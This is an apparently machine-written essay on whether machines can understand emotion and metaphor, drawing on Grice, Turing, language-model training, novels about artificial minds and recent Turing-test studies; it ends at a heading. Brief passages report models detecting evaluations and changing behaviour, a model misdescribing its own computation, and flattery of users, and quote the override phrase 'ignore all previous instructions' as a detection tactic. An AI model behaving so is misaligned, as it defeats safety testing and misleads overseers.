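# Can machines learn to understand emotion and metaphor beyond their design?

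## What would it be for a machine to understand more than it was designed to?

Whether a machine can learn to understand emotion and metaphor is a question for linguistics, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. It concerns language in which people mean more than they literally say. Suppose one student asks another, "Are you coming tonight?" and he answers, "I have an exam tomorrow." He hasn't literally said whether he is coming, but she knows at once that he is staying in.

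### Implied meaning and metaphor

Such cases belong to pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies what speakers mean in context beyond the literal meaning of their words. The student's unstated message, that he is not coming, is an implicature, a term the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) introduced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* opens with nearly the same exchange, about a party and a speaker who has to work. An implicature of this kind depends on the occasion. If the question had been "What are you doing tomorrow?", the same answer would not have been a refusal. The speaker can also cancel the implicature by adding "but I might come for an hour", without contradicting himself.

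Grice explained how hearers get from the words to the implicature using a Cooperative Principle, that people contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Under its four maxims, speakers should be truthful, as informative as the purpose requires, relevant and clear. The hearer in the example can then reason that the speaker's exam would be beside the point unless it bore on tonight. People revise and sleep before exams, and the speaker knows that the hearer knows this. The speaker has done nothing to stop the hearer drawing the obvious conclusion, so he must mean that he is not coming.

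Grice's principle describes well what hearers conclude, but a programmer could not simply implement it. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, and the Gricean explanation is that she would have said "all" if she could. But the same reasoning would show that she is denying that several athletes smoke, which hardly anyone would take her to mean. Critics whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews conclude that the derivation looks convincing only because we already know the answer. Speakers also don't always cooperate. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank may reply that he took his mother to the hospital that day, implying a denial in order to mislead. Besides Grice's principle, hearers rely on custom and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

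Metaphor makes similar demands. Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in *Metaphor*, define it as describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. In "my job is a jail", the job is the target, the thing being described, and the jail is the source, the thing that supplies the terms (older writers say tenor and vehicle). Often a set of correspondences connects the two. When people talk of love as a journey, the lovers are travellers, their problems are bumps in the road and a decision is a fork. A hearer has to work out which features of the source carry over, and sometimes more than one answer is reasonable. A commentator who calls Iraq "Bush's Vietnam" may mean that the United States lost, or that its reasons for going to war were just as misguided.

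Emotion and metaphor are considered together here partly because people so often use metaphor to talk about emotion. According to conceptual metaphor theory, one of several competing accounts, people understand abstract things such as emotions through what they know of concrete ones. The metaphors differ between languages. Flusberg and Matlock mention that in Indonesian the seat of emotion is the liver, not the heart.

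### Four things people call understanding an emotion

Suppose the student had answered, "I have an exam tomorrow and I'm drowning." He doesn't name a feeling, but his friend may describe him as anxious or overwhelmed. She may also predict that the feeling will make him sleep badly and snap at his flatmate. She may respond fittingly, probably by bringing him dinner and not mentioning that he should have started earlier. Or she may have the feeling herself, because she catches his dread or is sitting the same exam.

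In ordinary speech we call all of this "understanding how he feels", and among friends the abilities mostly occur together, but a person can have some without the others. A toddler in a rage has the emotion but cannot name it. A swindler may be excellent at recognising loneliness and predicting what a lonely person will do, and then use both skills against her. An experienced nurse can recognise a patient's fear, foresee how it will affect him and calm him without being afraid.

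These distinctions matter for a machine because each kind of understanding requires different evidence. Testers can score its naming of emotions against an answer key and check its predictions against what people go on to do. A fitting response is harder to test because somebody has to judge it, ideally the person who received it. Correct answers alone don't settle whether the machine feels anything, however many it gives.

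### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

The suspicion that a machine can do only what its makers arranged is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer designed by Charles Babbage, and warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

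The mathematician Alan Turing took up this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which he proposed to judge machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing (1950) gave more than one answer, and some are better than others. He replied to the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the complaint wrongly assumed that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

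That is true, but it does not fully answer Lovelace's objection. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a program he had written for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. Yet the machine was doing exactly what he had programmed it to do. Surprise depends on what the onlooker knows, so it is weak evidence that a machine has gone beyond its design.

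Turing's better answer concerns learning. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might program a machine fit for the imitation game in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped a child's mind would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one such child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

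Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. Events that lead up to a reward signal become more likely to happen again, and those that lead up to a punishment signal become less likely. Turing remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", so a machine could learn from reward without having any emotion. If the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders.

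Turing pointed out that whoever teaches a learning machine will often know very little about how it works internally, even if he can partly predict what it will do. A programmer in ordinary computing, by contrast, tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher's ignorance is the feature most relevant to Lovelace's claim that a machine does only what we know how to order, which Turing thought looked strange when applied to such a pupil.

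A defender of Lovelace could reply that the teaching is itself an order, since fixed rules govern how the machine learns, and everything else follows from those rules and the lessons. Turing granted that the fixed rules never change, but said that the rules that change during learning are less pretentious ones with "only an ephemeral validity". Whether that answers the objection depends on whether a maker who orders a machine to learn has also ordered whatever it learns. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. His experiments with a child machine had taught it only a few things, by a method he called too unorthodox for the experiments to count as a success.

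### How a language model is made

Language models are the closest thing so far to Turing's proposal. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its makers build it in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The makers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's parameters start at random values, so its output is noise at first. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction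 that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process with more text. The result is a base model. It continues text well, but it may respond to a question with another question, because questions often come in lists in the corpus.

The second stage is post-training, which turns the base model into something that answers people. The makers typically show it examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. They also have people or other programs score its answers, then adjust the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is close to Turing's rewards and punishments, but it comes after a stage in which every token of the corpus has already been used to correct the model slightly. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

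The makers therefore choose the network's architecture and size, the text, the objective of predicting the next token, the example answers and the standards for judging, but not the values of the parameters or the procedures that those values end up carrying out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that people do not directly program models like the company's Claude models, which learn their own strategies from data, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

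Some experts are not worried that models are opaque, Fortune (2025) reported, because human minds are opaque too, even to their owners, and we rely on people all the same. That is a reasonable argument about trust, but it doesn't help explain how a model reached a good answer. Asking the model may not help either. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Fortune of a case in which a model's answer described running a calculation, but the team's tools for tracing the model's internal activity found no evidence of one.

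We should not read too much into the fact that a model's makers did not set out to teach it about emotion. When they chose a corpus of human writing, they also chose its novels, advice columns, quarrels and letters of condolence, in which people name feelings, explain them and show what they lead to. The model may therefore have had extensive training in emotion that nobody planned.

### Four senses of "beyond its design"

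If "design" means everything the makers chose, including the data and the feedback, then in one sense nothing a model does is beyond its design, because it all comes from those choices and some chance. The same may be true of people. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. "Beyond its design" is useful only in a narrower sense, and writers on the subject use at least four such senses.

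In the weakest sense, a machine understands more than it was designed to if nobody wrote the skill as rules. Claude can speak dozens of languages, for example, though no programmer typed in a French grammar. This refutes a crude version of Lovelace's objection, but the standard is low, because any skill that a network acquires in training meets it.

A skill is stronger evidence that a machine understands more than it was designed to if the skill was not an explicit training target. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time. According to a summary on the blog unpredictabletokens, when the model writes rhyming verse, it seems to choose the rhyme word at the start of the line and then write the line to fit. Pretraining scores one token at a time and has no explicit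 target for planning. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted another result from the same work, that the model uses similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. Next-token prediction does not explicitly require this either. Still, training can favour a skill without making it an explicit target. A network that has already chosen the rhyme can predict rhymed verse more easily, and people who judged the model's answers may have liked its better poems.

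A skill may also go beyond the design by working on cases absent from the training data. Suppose a novelist writes this morning, "Her apology was a receipt," and a model trained last year explains that the apology proved a transaction had taken place and had no warmth in it. If the line is new, no one could have supplied that answer in advance. The main difficulty in practice is knowing whether a line is new enough, because training corpora are vast and their owners seldom publish them, and a new sentence may closely resemble one that is common on the internet.

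Finally, people say a system has gone beyond its design when it does something its makers did not want. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same report that heise online covered, says that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

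A skill can pass one of these tests and fail another. Engineers might train a network on thousands of sentences that people have labelled "angry", "sad" or "afraid". Nobody wrote the network's rules, and it may do well on new sentences, but its makers wanted this skill and trained it directly. A hand-written adding program gives correct sums for numbers no one has added before, but it only follows rules its programmer wrote. A chatbot that flatters an unhappy user may be doing something that its makers dislike but that it learned from their own feedback, because the people who rated its answers enjoyed flattery.

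For emotion and metaphor, the two most important senses of "beyond its design" are that nobody set the ability as a training target and that the model succeeds on new cases. A model that meets both has at least not been trained on the answers. Whether its makers wanted the ability matters a great deal for safety, but it is poor evidence about understanding, since ordinary bugs are unwanted too.

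## How does fiction separate a machine that imitates from one that understands?

Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995) is about an attempt to teach a machine to read literature. The title refers to the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue, Galatea, which a goddess brings to life. Powers replaces the statue with a neural network. He wrote the novel more than twenty years before the first large language models, but his characters already disagree about whether a network that produces the right words has understood them, and he gives good arguments to more than one side.

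### Lentz's bet

The narrator, Richard, is a novelist who shares his author's name and parts of his life. He is spending a year as the token humanist at a wealthy research centre, where he meets Philip Lentz, an expert on neural networks with a low opinion of English departments. Lentz bets his colleagues that he can build a network that Richard can teach, in ten months, to sit a Master's examination in English literature alongside a graduate student. The judge will have to work out which answer came from the machine.

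In *Parody as Cultural Memory in Richard Powers's Galatea 2.2*, the literary critic Anca Rosu (2002) traces the bet to Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, in which a professor of phonetics wagers that he can pass a flower-seller off as a duchess. Lentz's bet is also about passing for something, and he can win it even if the network understands nothing. He suspects that students don't need to understand much either. When he asks what an English student must do to show reading comprehension, Richard replies, "Take some classes. Write some papers." Richard later rattles off a parody of literary theory, and Lentz says they need only move "privilege" and "reify" up the network's list of common verbs and retrain it.

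Rosu remarks that many real students do much the same with these words and seem profound. If a candidate can pass that way, the examination is weak evidence of understanding, whether a person or a machine takes it.

Richard thinks real reading is far harder, and his example is a line from Tennyson's "The Eagle": "He clasps the crag with crooked hands." To read it, he says, the network would have to know about mountains and nests, and about the difference between clasping and grasping. It would have to know that eagles don't have hands and that the poem isn't really about an eagle. Somebody would have to teach it loneliness, how a metaphor works and how nineteenth-century England worked. Rosu thinks Richard is exaggerating on purpose to alarm Lentz. Still, the word "hands" alone makes the bird something like a person, and a reader who misses that will probably miss the loneliness too.

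Lentz answers that nobody has to teach these things one by one. He says the network's knowledge will be "a by-product of the shape its weight-landscape takes" (the weights are its parameters). He also thinks that human comprehension is cruder than Richard supposes, more like buckshot than a well-aimed bullet. Engineers later built language models on roughly the same hope, although this took much more text than Richard could have read aloud.

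### Helen's education

Lentz and Richard work through a series of implementations, lettered A to H. The early ones fall short much as a small child does. *Artificial Humanities* (Beguš, 2025) follows the network from babble to two-word sentences, and then to Implementation E, which learns to talk more or less from print alone. Richard reads to all of them, and like a child the network starts demanding more stories. The method is close to the one Turing planned for his child machine.

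Implementation H asks, "Am I a boy or a girl?" Richard tells it that it is a little girl, hopes he is right, and names her Helen. By then she runs on many machines at once, so no one could point to any one of them as Helen.

Helen's lessons begin with the literary canon. As the examination approaches, her teachers also give her six hundred scanned books on CD-ROM, which Richard feels is a kind of cheating. He doesn't think Helen knows these books. She can look up a passage, as a student with a computer could, but she has to feed the text through her own network and mull it over before it becomes part of what she knows. Rosu connects this with Richard's memories of two men who knew poems by heart: the professor who made him give up physics for literature, and his father, whose taste was less respectable but whose passionate reciting moved his son. For Richard, knowing a poem means having connected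 it with other things and caring about it, and storing the text on a disc involves neither.

Once Helen has read the canon, Richard gives her the news, with its murders and rages, and she wants no more to do with people. "I don't want to play anymore," she says. Richard tries to win her back by telling her about his own life, including his long and unhappy romance with a woman he calls C. Helen returns in time for the examination.

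### The examination

The question consists of two lines from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, beginning "Be not afeard: the isle is full of noises". Caliban, enslaved on his own island by the magician Prospero, is calming two frightened newcomers by telling them that the island's sounds and "sweet airs", or tunes, will do them no harm.

Helen answers in a few sentences. "You are the ones who can hear airs," she writes. She says people can be frightened or encouraged, and can hold things, break them and fix them. She says she has never felt at home and calls the world "an awful place to be dropped down halfway". She then asks Richard to see everything for her and shuts herself down.

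Her rival, a student whom Richard calls A., submits a sophisticated postcolonial reading of the play, and the judge prefers it. Lentz has lost his bet, but Helen's failure to pass for a student is also the best reason to think she is doing more than imitating one. A network that had only learned to produce what examiners like would have written about privilege and reification. Helen instead reads the lines as being about hearing and fear, notices that they comfort only someone who can have both, and says that she cannot.

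Helen's answer is also a rather good interpretation, and it suits Caliban although it never mentions him. Beguš points out that Caliban too learned to speak from a master, and that Shakespeare gives this supposed monster some of the most beautiful lines in the play. "Dropped down halfway" is a metaphor for Helen's own condition, since she has a great deal of language and hardly any senses. Richard cannot have taught her to use the words this way, and she is unlikely to have found that use in a library of books by and about human beings.

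A sceptic can explain most of this as imitation. Literature is full of outsiders who lament that they have no home. Beguš compares Helen with the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, who also acquires language and literature but is still rejected by people. A network that had absorbed enough of these laments might well produce another when the question quoted Caliban, just as it might produce jargon when asked about theory. On this account, Helen is imitating the wrong kind of writer for the bet.

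An earlier scene allows the same two explanations. Richard quotes the abolitionist Frederick Douglass: "Once you learn to read you will be forever free." Helen says that this "means I want to be free". Beguš takes this, Helen's first use of the word "I", as a sign that the network has become self-reflective. That conclusion seems hasty, because ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, swapped "you" and "I" by rule, without any self-reflection. But swapping pronouns doesn't explain the word "want", since Douglass says nothing about wanting. The wish comes from Helen, or at least from the network's associations with freedom.

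Helen has already decided to give up when she arrives for the examination, and Beguš considers her shutting herself down the strongest evidence of her free will. The shutdown is harder to explain as an attempt to flatter the judge or to win. But programs also stop for ordinary reasons, and books contain many moving farewells that a machine could imitate. Only Richard's account presents the shutdown as a decision, and there are good reasons not to rely on it.

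### The teacher as subject

Before the examination, a bomb threat empties the building where Richard teaches. He panics about Helen, whom he cannot carry to safety because she has no single location, and he keeps worrying after the police find no bomb. When he insists that she is conscious, Lentz replies that she is aware of nothing and tells him, "All the meanings are yours."

Richard learns later that his colleagues have been watching him. "You think the bet was about the machine?" a scientist named Diana Hartrick asks. He had thought they were teaching a machine to read, but he now concludes that the bet was about "teaching a human to tell". "Tell" has two meanings here. Richard has had to learn to tell a person from a machine, which he does badly, and at the end of the novel he can also tell stories again, after a year of being unable to get past the first line of his next book.

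Rhee, in *Misidentification's Promise*, calls this hidden experiment the Richard test. With each more capable version of the network, Richard becomes more inclined to treat it as a person. Rhee argues that Lentz cared less about building an intelligent machine than about whether a man who understood the science behind it would still believe in it. Richard comes to believe in Helen and to love her.

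The reader has little basis for deciding whether Helen understands, because everything we know about her comes from a man whose judgement of her was being tested. He is also a professional novelist who could easily have improved her lines. Powers provides no independent transcript or inspection of the weights. The judge in the bet sees only a written answer, so he is no better able to tell what produced it.

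Lentz's argument is less convincing than it sounds, however. Richard does supply meanings when he listens to Helen, but he would also do so when listening to a person. The student who says "I have an exam tomorrow" relies on his friend to work out that he is staying in, and that doesn't imply he meant nothing. Lentz would need to show that the network contributes no meaning of its own. His expertise in neural networks doesn't enable him to do that because, as he says himself, knowledge would arise from the shape of the weights, which nobody in the novel can read.

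Powers complicates the matter further with Lentz's wife, Audrey, whom Lentz visits in the nursing home where she lives after a brain injury. Audrey has all five senses but forms no new memories, while Helen can connect any set of ideas but has only the most rudimentary eyes and ears. Audrey has lost much of what Helen is good at, yet no one concludes that Audrey was only ever imitating a person. Powers gives no single measure for ranking the two.

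### A robot that simulates love

Powers never shows what happens inside Helen. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", prints his robot's reasoning line by line in his short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004).

The robot R781 cleans a small apartment for Eliza Rambo, a single mother addicted to alcohol and crack. It looks like a giant metal spider and has a slightly repellent voice, because the law forbids household robots that a child might take for a person. Rambo neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis, who has stopped eating. When R781 warns her that he will die without human love, she swears at it and tells it to love the baby itself.

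Most people would take this to mean "Leave me alone." R781 misses the implied meaning and records the remark as Command 337. It reasons that robots cannot love, so it cannot obey literally, and it looks for a non-literal interpretation and settles on simulating love. Its program puts a value of −0.900 on letting a person believe that a robot is a person, but simulating love for Travis comes out at 0.902, so R781 chooses the simulation by a margin of 0.002. It wraps itself in a blanket, gives itself a face like a Barbie doll's and talks to Travis in the voice that mothers use with babies, and he drinks his bottle.

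Rambo then throws them both out, and the police find a disguised robot in the street with a baby in its arms. A captain asks whether it loves him. "I am simulating loving the baby," R781 replies. While billions of people watch, a committee of experts discusses the case. A professor of humanities suggests that the robot may really love Travis. A Berkeley philosopher says that nobody could program a robot to love. This may be a joke aimed at John Searle, who used his Chinese room argument to deny that running a program is enough for understanding.

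The computer scientists on the committee say that they could program a robot to love but haven't done so with R781. It has no attachment to Travis and would give the same care to any other baby who led it to the same calculations. Its manufacturer adds that once R781 calculates that Travis can barely survive without it, it will "drop the baby like a hot potato". A tester could therefore distinguish love from its simulation by exchanging the babies or making Travis slightly better, but not by looking at what R781 has done so far.

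Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, concludes that McCarthy defines love by behaviour, as the display of attachment to a particular individual. That goes somewhat further than McCarthy's story, in which the computer scientists say only that they would give a loving robot such attachments. An engineer could make R781 pass this test of love by instructing it to prefer Travis over other babies, but few people would then say that it loved him. The test is better at exposing some cases of simulation, though a good children's nurse, who gives the same care to whichever baby is in the cot, would fail it without pretending.

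### Upbringing, reflexes and observation

R781 leaves the factory with most of its abilities installed, but in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), the most important abilities have to be taught. A company sells digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn from their owners. Ana Alvarado, a former zoo trainer, teaches the first of them to speak and behave. After the company closes, she spends years bringing up a digient named Jax.

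Businesses in the story want digients that have adult minds, but they don't want to spend years raising them. Ana comes to believe this is impossible. She thinks it would take twenty years to give a digient the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter procedure gives the same result. Anyone can copy Jax in a moment, but the copy's mind is still the product of the years Ana spent raising Jax.

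Chiang distinguishes a stock of correct responses from the judgement a person acquires by living with others. Reading that an apology should be specific teaches someone something about apologies, but not what a person learns by making several bad ones to the same friend. Chiang has also been sceptical of actual language models. Beguš reports that Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the Web" and that he thinks language requires intent and present machines lack it.

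Yet language models make Ana's claim less obvious than it seemed in 2010. In months of training, they learn to talk about embarrassment and grief in some detail because millions of people who had experienced both wrote about them. Text may preserve much of what those people learned, or mainly what they said about it. We can't tell which from Jax's fate, because Chiang chose to make the shortcuts fail.

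In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the difference lies in a reflex. The bounty hunter Rick Deckard has to identify androids who look and talk like humans. He uses the Voigt-Kampff test, describing situations that often involve cruelty to animals while his instruments measure blushing and tiny movements of the eye muscles. What the subject says matters little. When Deckard asks Rachael Rosen how she would react to the gift of a calfskin wallet, she gives the right answer, that she would refuse it and report the giver to the police, but she does not react physically as a human would.

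Rachael's supposed uncle, who makes androids, almost persuades Deckard that she is a human who grew up on a spaceship and that the test has misclassified her. Deckard discovers the lie when he asks one more question and she reacts slightly too late. But the police have a more serious worry, because psychiatrists suspect that a small group of human patients with unusually flat emotional responses would also fail the test. Deckard's superior points out that the police would kill these people by mistake. Yet Phil Resch, a bounty hunter who appears to enjoy killing, takes the test and turns out to be human.

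Dick's test usefully separates feeling something from knowing what one should say, but it is a poor test of whether someone understands emotion. Rachael must understand the question about the wallet quite well to lie about it successfully, and the psychiatric patients may understand other people's distress without blushing at it.

Woodward's *Structures of Feeling, “New” Feelings* discusses the novel and its film adaptation, *Blade Runner*, among works in which artificial beings come alive because their authors credit them with feeling, especially sympathy and self-sacrifice. This seems truer of the film, since in the novel an android cuts legs off a live spider to see whether it can manage with four.

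The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is Klara, a solar-powered android called an Artificial Friend, made as a companion for a child. She first learns about people by watching the street from a shop window. One day she sees an elderly man and woman meet, apparently after many years, and hold each other tightly. They look both happy and upset, which puzzles her. The shop's manager explains that people sometimes feel pain alongside their happiness. Klara remembers this and becomes a subtle observer of the family who buy her for their daughter, Josie.

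From the same window, Klara sees a beggar and his dog lying so still that she takes them for dead. The next day they are alive, and the sun is shining strongly on them. She concludes that the Sun has revived them, as it revives her. When Josie becomes gravely ill, Klara begs the Sun for help and promises to destroy a machine that pollutes the air. Josie recovers after sunlight fills her bedroom, and Klara never finds out that she may have been wrong.

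In both cases, Klara watches carefully, generalises from a few examples and remembers what she has seen. With the couple, she has a manager who can tell her what she is looking at, but she keeps most of her theory about the Sun to herself, so nobody corrects it. A tester who asked only about reunions would conclude that Klara understood people very well, while one who asked only about illness would think her hopelessly confused. If a real machine has learned from a narrow view of the world, its correct answers on one subject may likewise be a poor guide to what it believes about another.

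### Have such stories misdirected AI?

Beguš argues that AI took a humanlike direction partly because stories like these had taught people to imagine it that way, often as an artificial woman who learns to speak. She traces the idea from Shaw's flower-seller, Eliza Doolittle, to the chatbot ELIZA and modern virtual assistants. As a result, she argues, engineers have tried too hard to imitate people and have neglected what machines might do differently. She says we should "conceptualize, build, and use AI as a fundamentally nonhuman agent", even if it seems human to us. In her reading, the people around Helen show the same narrow imagination, because they can regard her only as an inadequate human being.

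The names and resemblances are real, but they are better evidence of a shared interest than of fiction's influence. People like stories about artificial people, and some also like building artificial people. Language models would probably sound human even if no engineer had ever read a novel about a robot, because they learn from human writing and from human judges who reward the answers they like.

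That writing includes science fiction, though, so stories can influence the machine more directly. In Nautilus' *Making AI More Human*, the interviewer raised the worry that models trained on stories about the Terminator and the murderous computer HAL 9000 may have learned to behave like those characters. Beguš said she shared the worry, but neither of them mentioned an experiment that had tested it.

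She is more persuasive on how difficult it is to imagine a mind unlike ours. One of her examples in Nautilus is the film *Her*, in which the virtual assistant Samantha outgrows her human boyfriend. Samantha cannot explain to him what her world has become, so she compares it to a book whose letters are floating further and further apart. The target of the metaphor is a nonhuman experience, but the film-makers had to take the source from human life or the audience would not have understood it.

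Beguš reports an objection from Isabella Hermann, who writes that science fiction needs drama and that its machines are metaphors, so we should not treat them as statements about actual technology. This would be a sensible way to read *Galatea 2.2*, which Rosu thinks is largely about what it means to know literature and about English departments that have lost their prestige to computer science. Beguš answers that fiction and technology operate on different levels but are intertwined. She and Hermann could both be right, since a metaphor may mislead an engineer who takes it literally.

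Rhee doesn't discuss Beguš, but she takes a much kinder view of Richard's mistake. She thinks that confusing machines with people can be productive, because it unsettles both categories and makes new relationships possible. Beguš agrees that we can't help seeing a person in a machine that talks, but she wants designers to stop designing machines to encourage that illusion. Rhee's tolerance has some merit in literature, but it is less appealing as advice to someone who has to decide whether a real machine has understood a cry for help.

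### What the author decides

Fiction is good at showing which differences matter to us. Travis is warm and fed, and he would be no better off that afternoon if R781 loved him. Most readers still want to know whether the robot would abandon him, which suggests that by love we mean more than treating someone well on a given day.

But McCarthy decided that R781 doesn't love Travis. He could have given it a real attachment by adding a line to its diary, and nobody could have objected that the evidence pointed the other way. Powers included no line that settles the question for Helen, and rereading won't answer it, because there is no Helen outside the novel to examine. Both machines are invented, so neither story is evidence about what a machine can do.

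Whether a real language model understands or only imitates is a matter of fact, but no author can tell us the answer. Engineers can record every number inside the model, but those numbers are much harder to read than R781's diary, and Josh Batson's example of the untraced calculation is a reason not to rely on the model's own account. To learn whether a model's concern for an unhappy user is like R781's concern for Travis, a researcher therefore has to change the circumstances and see whether the concern persists, a test that McCarthy's committee only talked about.

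## Why might a perfect imitation still lack understanding?

Even a machine that showed concern for people in all circumstances would not have satisfied Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester. In his 1949 Lister Oration, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, he said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and knew that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be warmed by flattery. It could only signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

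*Can Machines Think*, an early philosophical paper that cites Jefferson's speech, similarly argues that if a machine said "I feel toothache", we would not take the words as we take a person's, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

### An oral examination on a sonnet

Turing quoted Jefferson's demand and replied that, taken strictly, it means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to other people, so we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing doubted that Jefferson wanted to give up this convention, so he offered him an oral examination of the kind teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it like a parrot.

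In Turing's imagined example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that "nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day". The witness then agrees that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's jolly old gentleman, is in a way a reminder of Christmas. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick surely wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

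This is a good test of metaphor. The line compares a person to a day, and the witness has to know which features of the day apply to the person, such as its warmth but not its number of daylight hours. The witness also has to know that the comparison is a compliment, that winter would spoil it and that Christmas is an exception. None of this is in the line. Because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer, a memorised essay on the sonnet would soon not be enough.

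But Turing wrote the witness's answers himself, so the conversation is a standard for machines to meet, not evidence that one could. He was also a little unfair to Jefferson. We can doubt that a machine has feelings without doubting that other people do, because their bodies and lives resemble ours. The conversation tests what the witness knows about feelings, and a witness could pass without ever having had one. Turing granted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve it before asking his question. That seems right for metaphor. We can ask whether a machine understands a metaphor without settling whether it is conscious, just as we can ask whether a nurse understands a patient's fear without asking whether she is afraid.

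### Playing the imitation game

The oral examination is a form of what Turing called the imitation game. In the original game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

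Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Some later organisers treated these figures as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they were a forecast, not part of the test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version of the test that most people now have in mind, in which a person and a machine both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator messaged the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. The table gives the share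 of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

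Every language model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some recent news and the rules of the game. The persona added instructions to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much and doesn't try hard to persuade anyone. The model was supposed to usually answer in fewer than five words, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and use a little slang.

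These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success. Its parameters were the same in both conditions, so whatever it had learned about people was available in both, and the difference came from how it presented itself. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine might fail for superficial reasons but can't win by superficial tricks alone, because in each game it has to seem more human than an actual person. This argument isn't quite convincing, because the person can also lose for superficial reasons, such as writing in careful sentences with full stops.

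In half of the games, interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, while only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Saying something bizarre worked better, as did typing a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". The models therefore handled ordinary talk about feelings well enough that strangers noticed nothing wrong, which is some evidence that they can respond fittingly. But the median game contained eight messages, and a witness who says five words at a time never has to explain a comparison, such as why Mr Pickwick is like Christmas.

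Later tests have had mixed results. Jones and Bergen repeated theirs with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in 41 per cent of games and LLaMa in 44 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues also ran their own test with no time limit, and in 37 games only one interrogator mistook the language model for the person. They suspect that models passed earlier tests because the games were short, but the 15-minute result counts somewhat against this. The choice of model may also explain the difference, because they used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in a May 2026 test that 36 people completed.

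These disagreements matter less to the philosophical question, which is what would follow if no interrogator could ever find the machine.

### Searle's Chinese room

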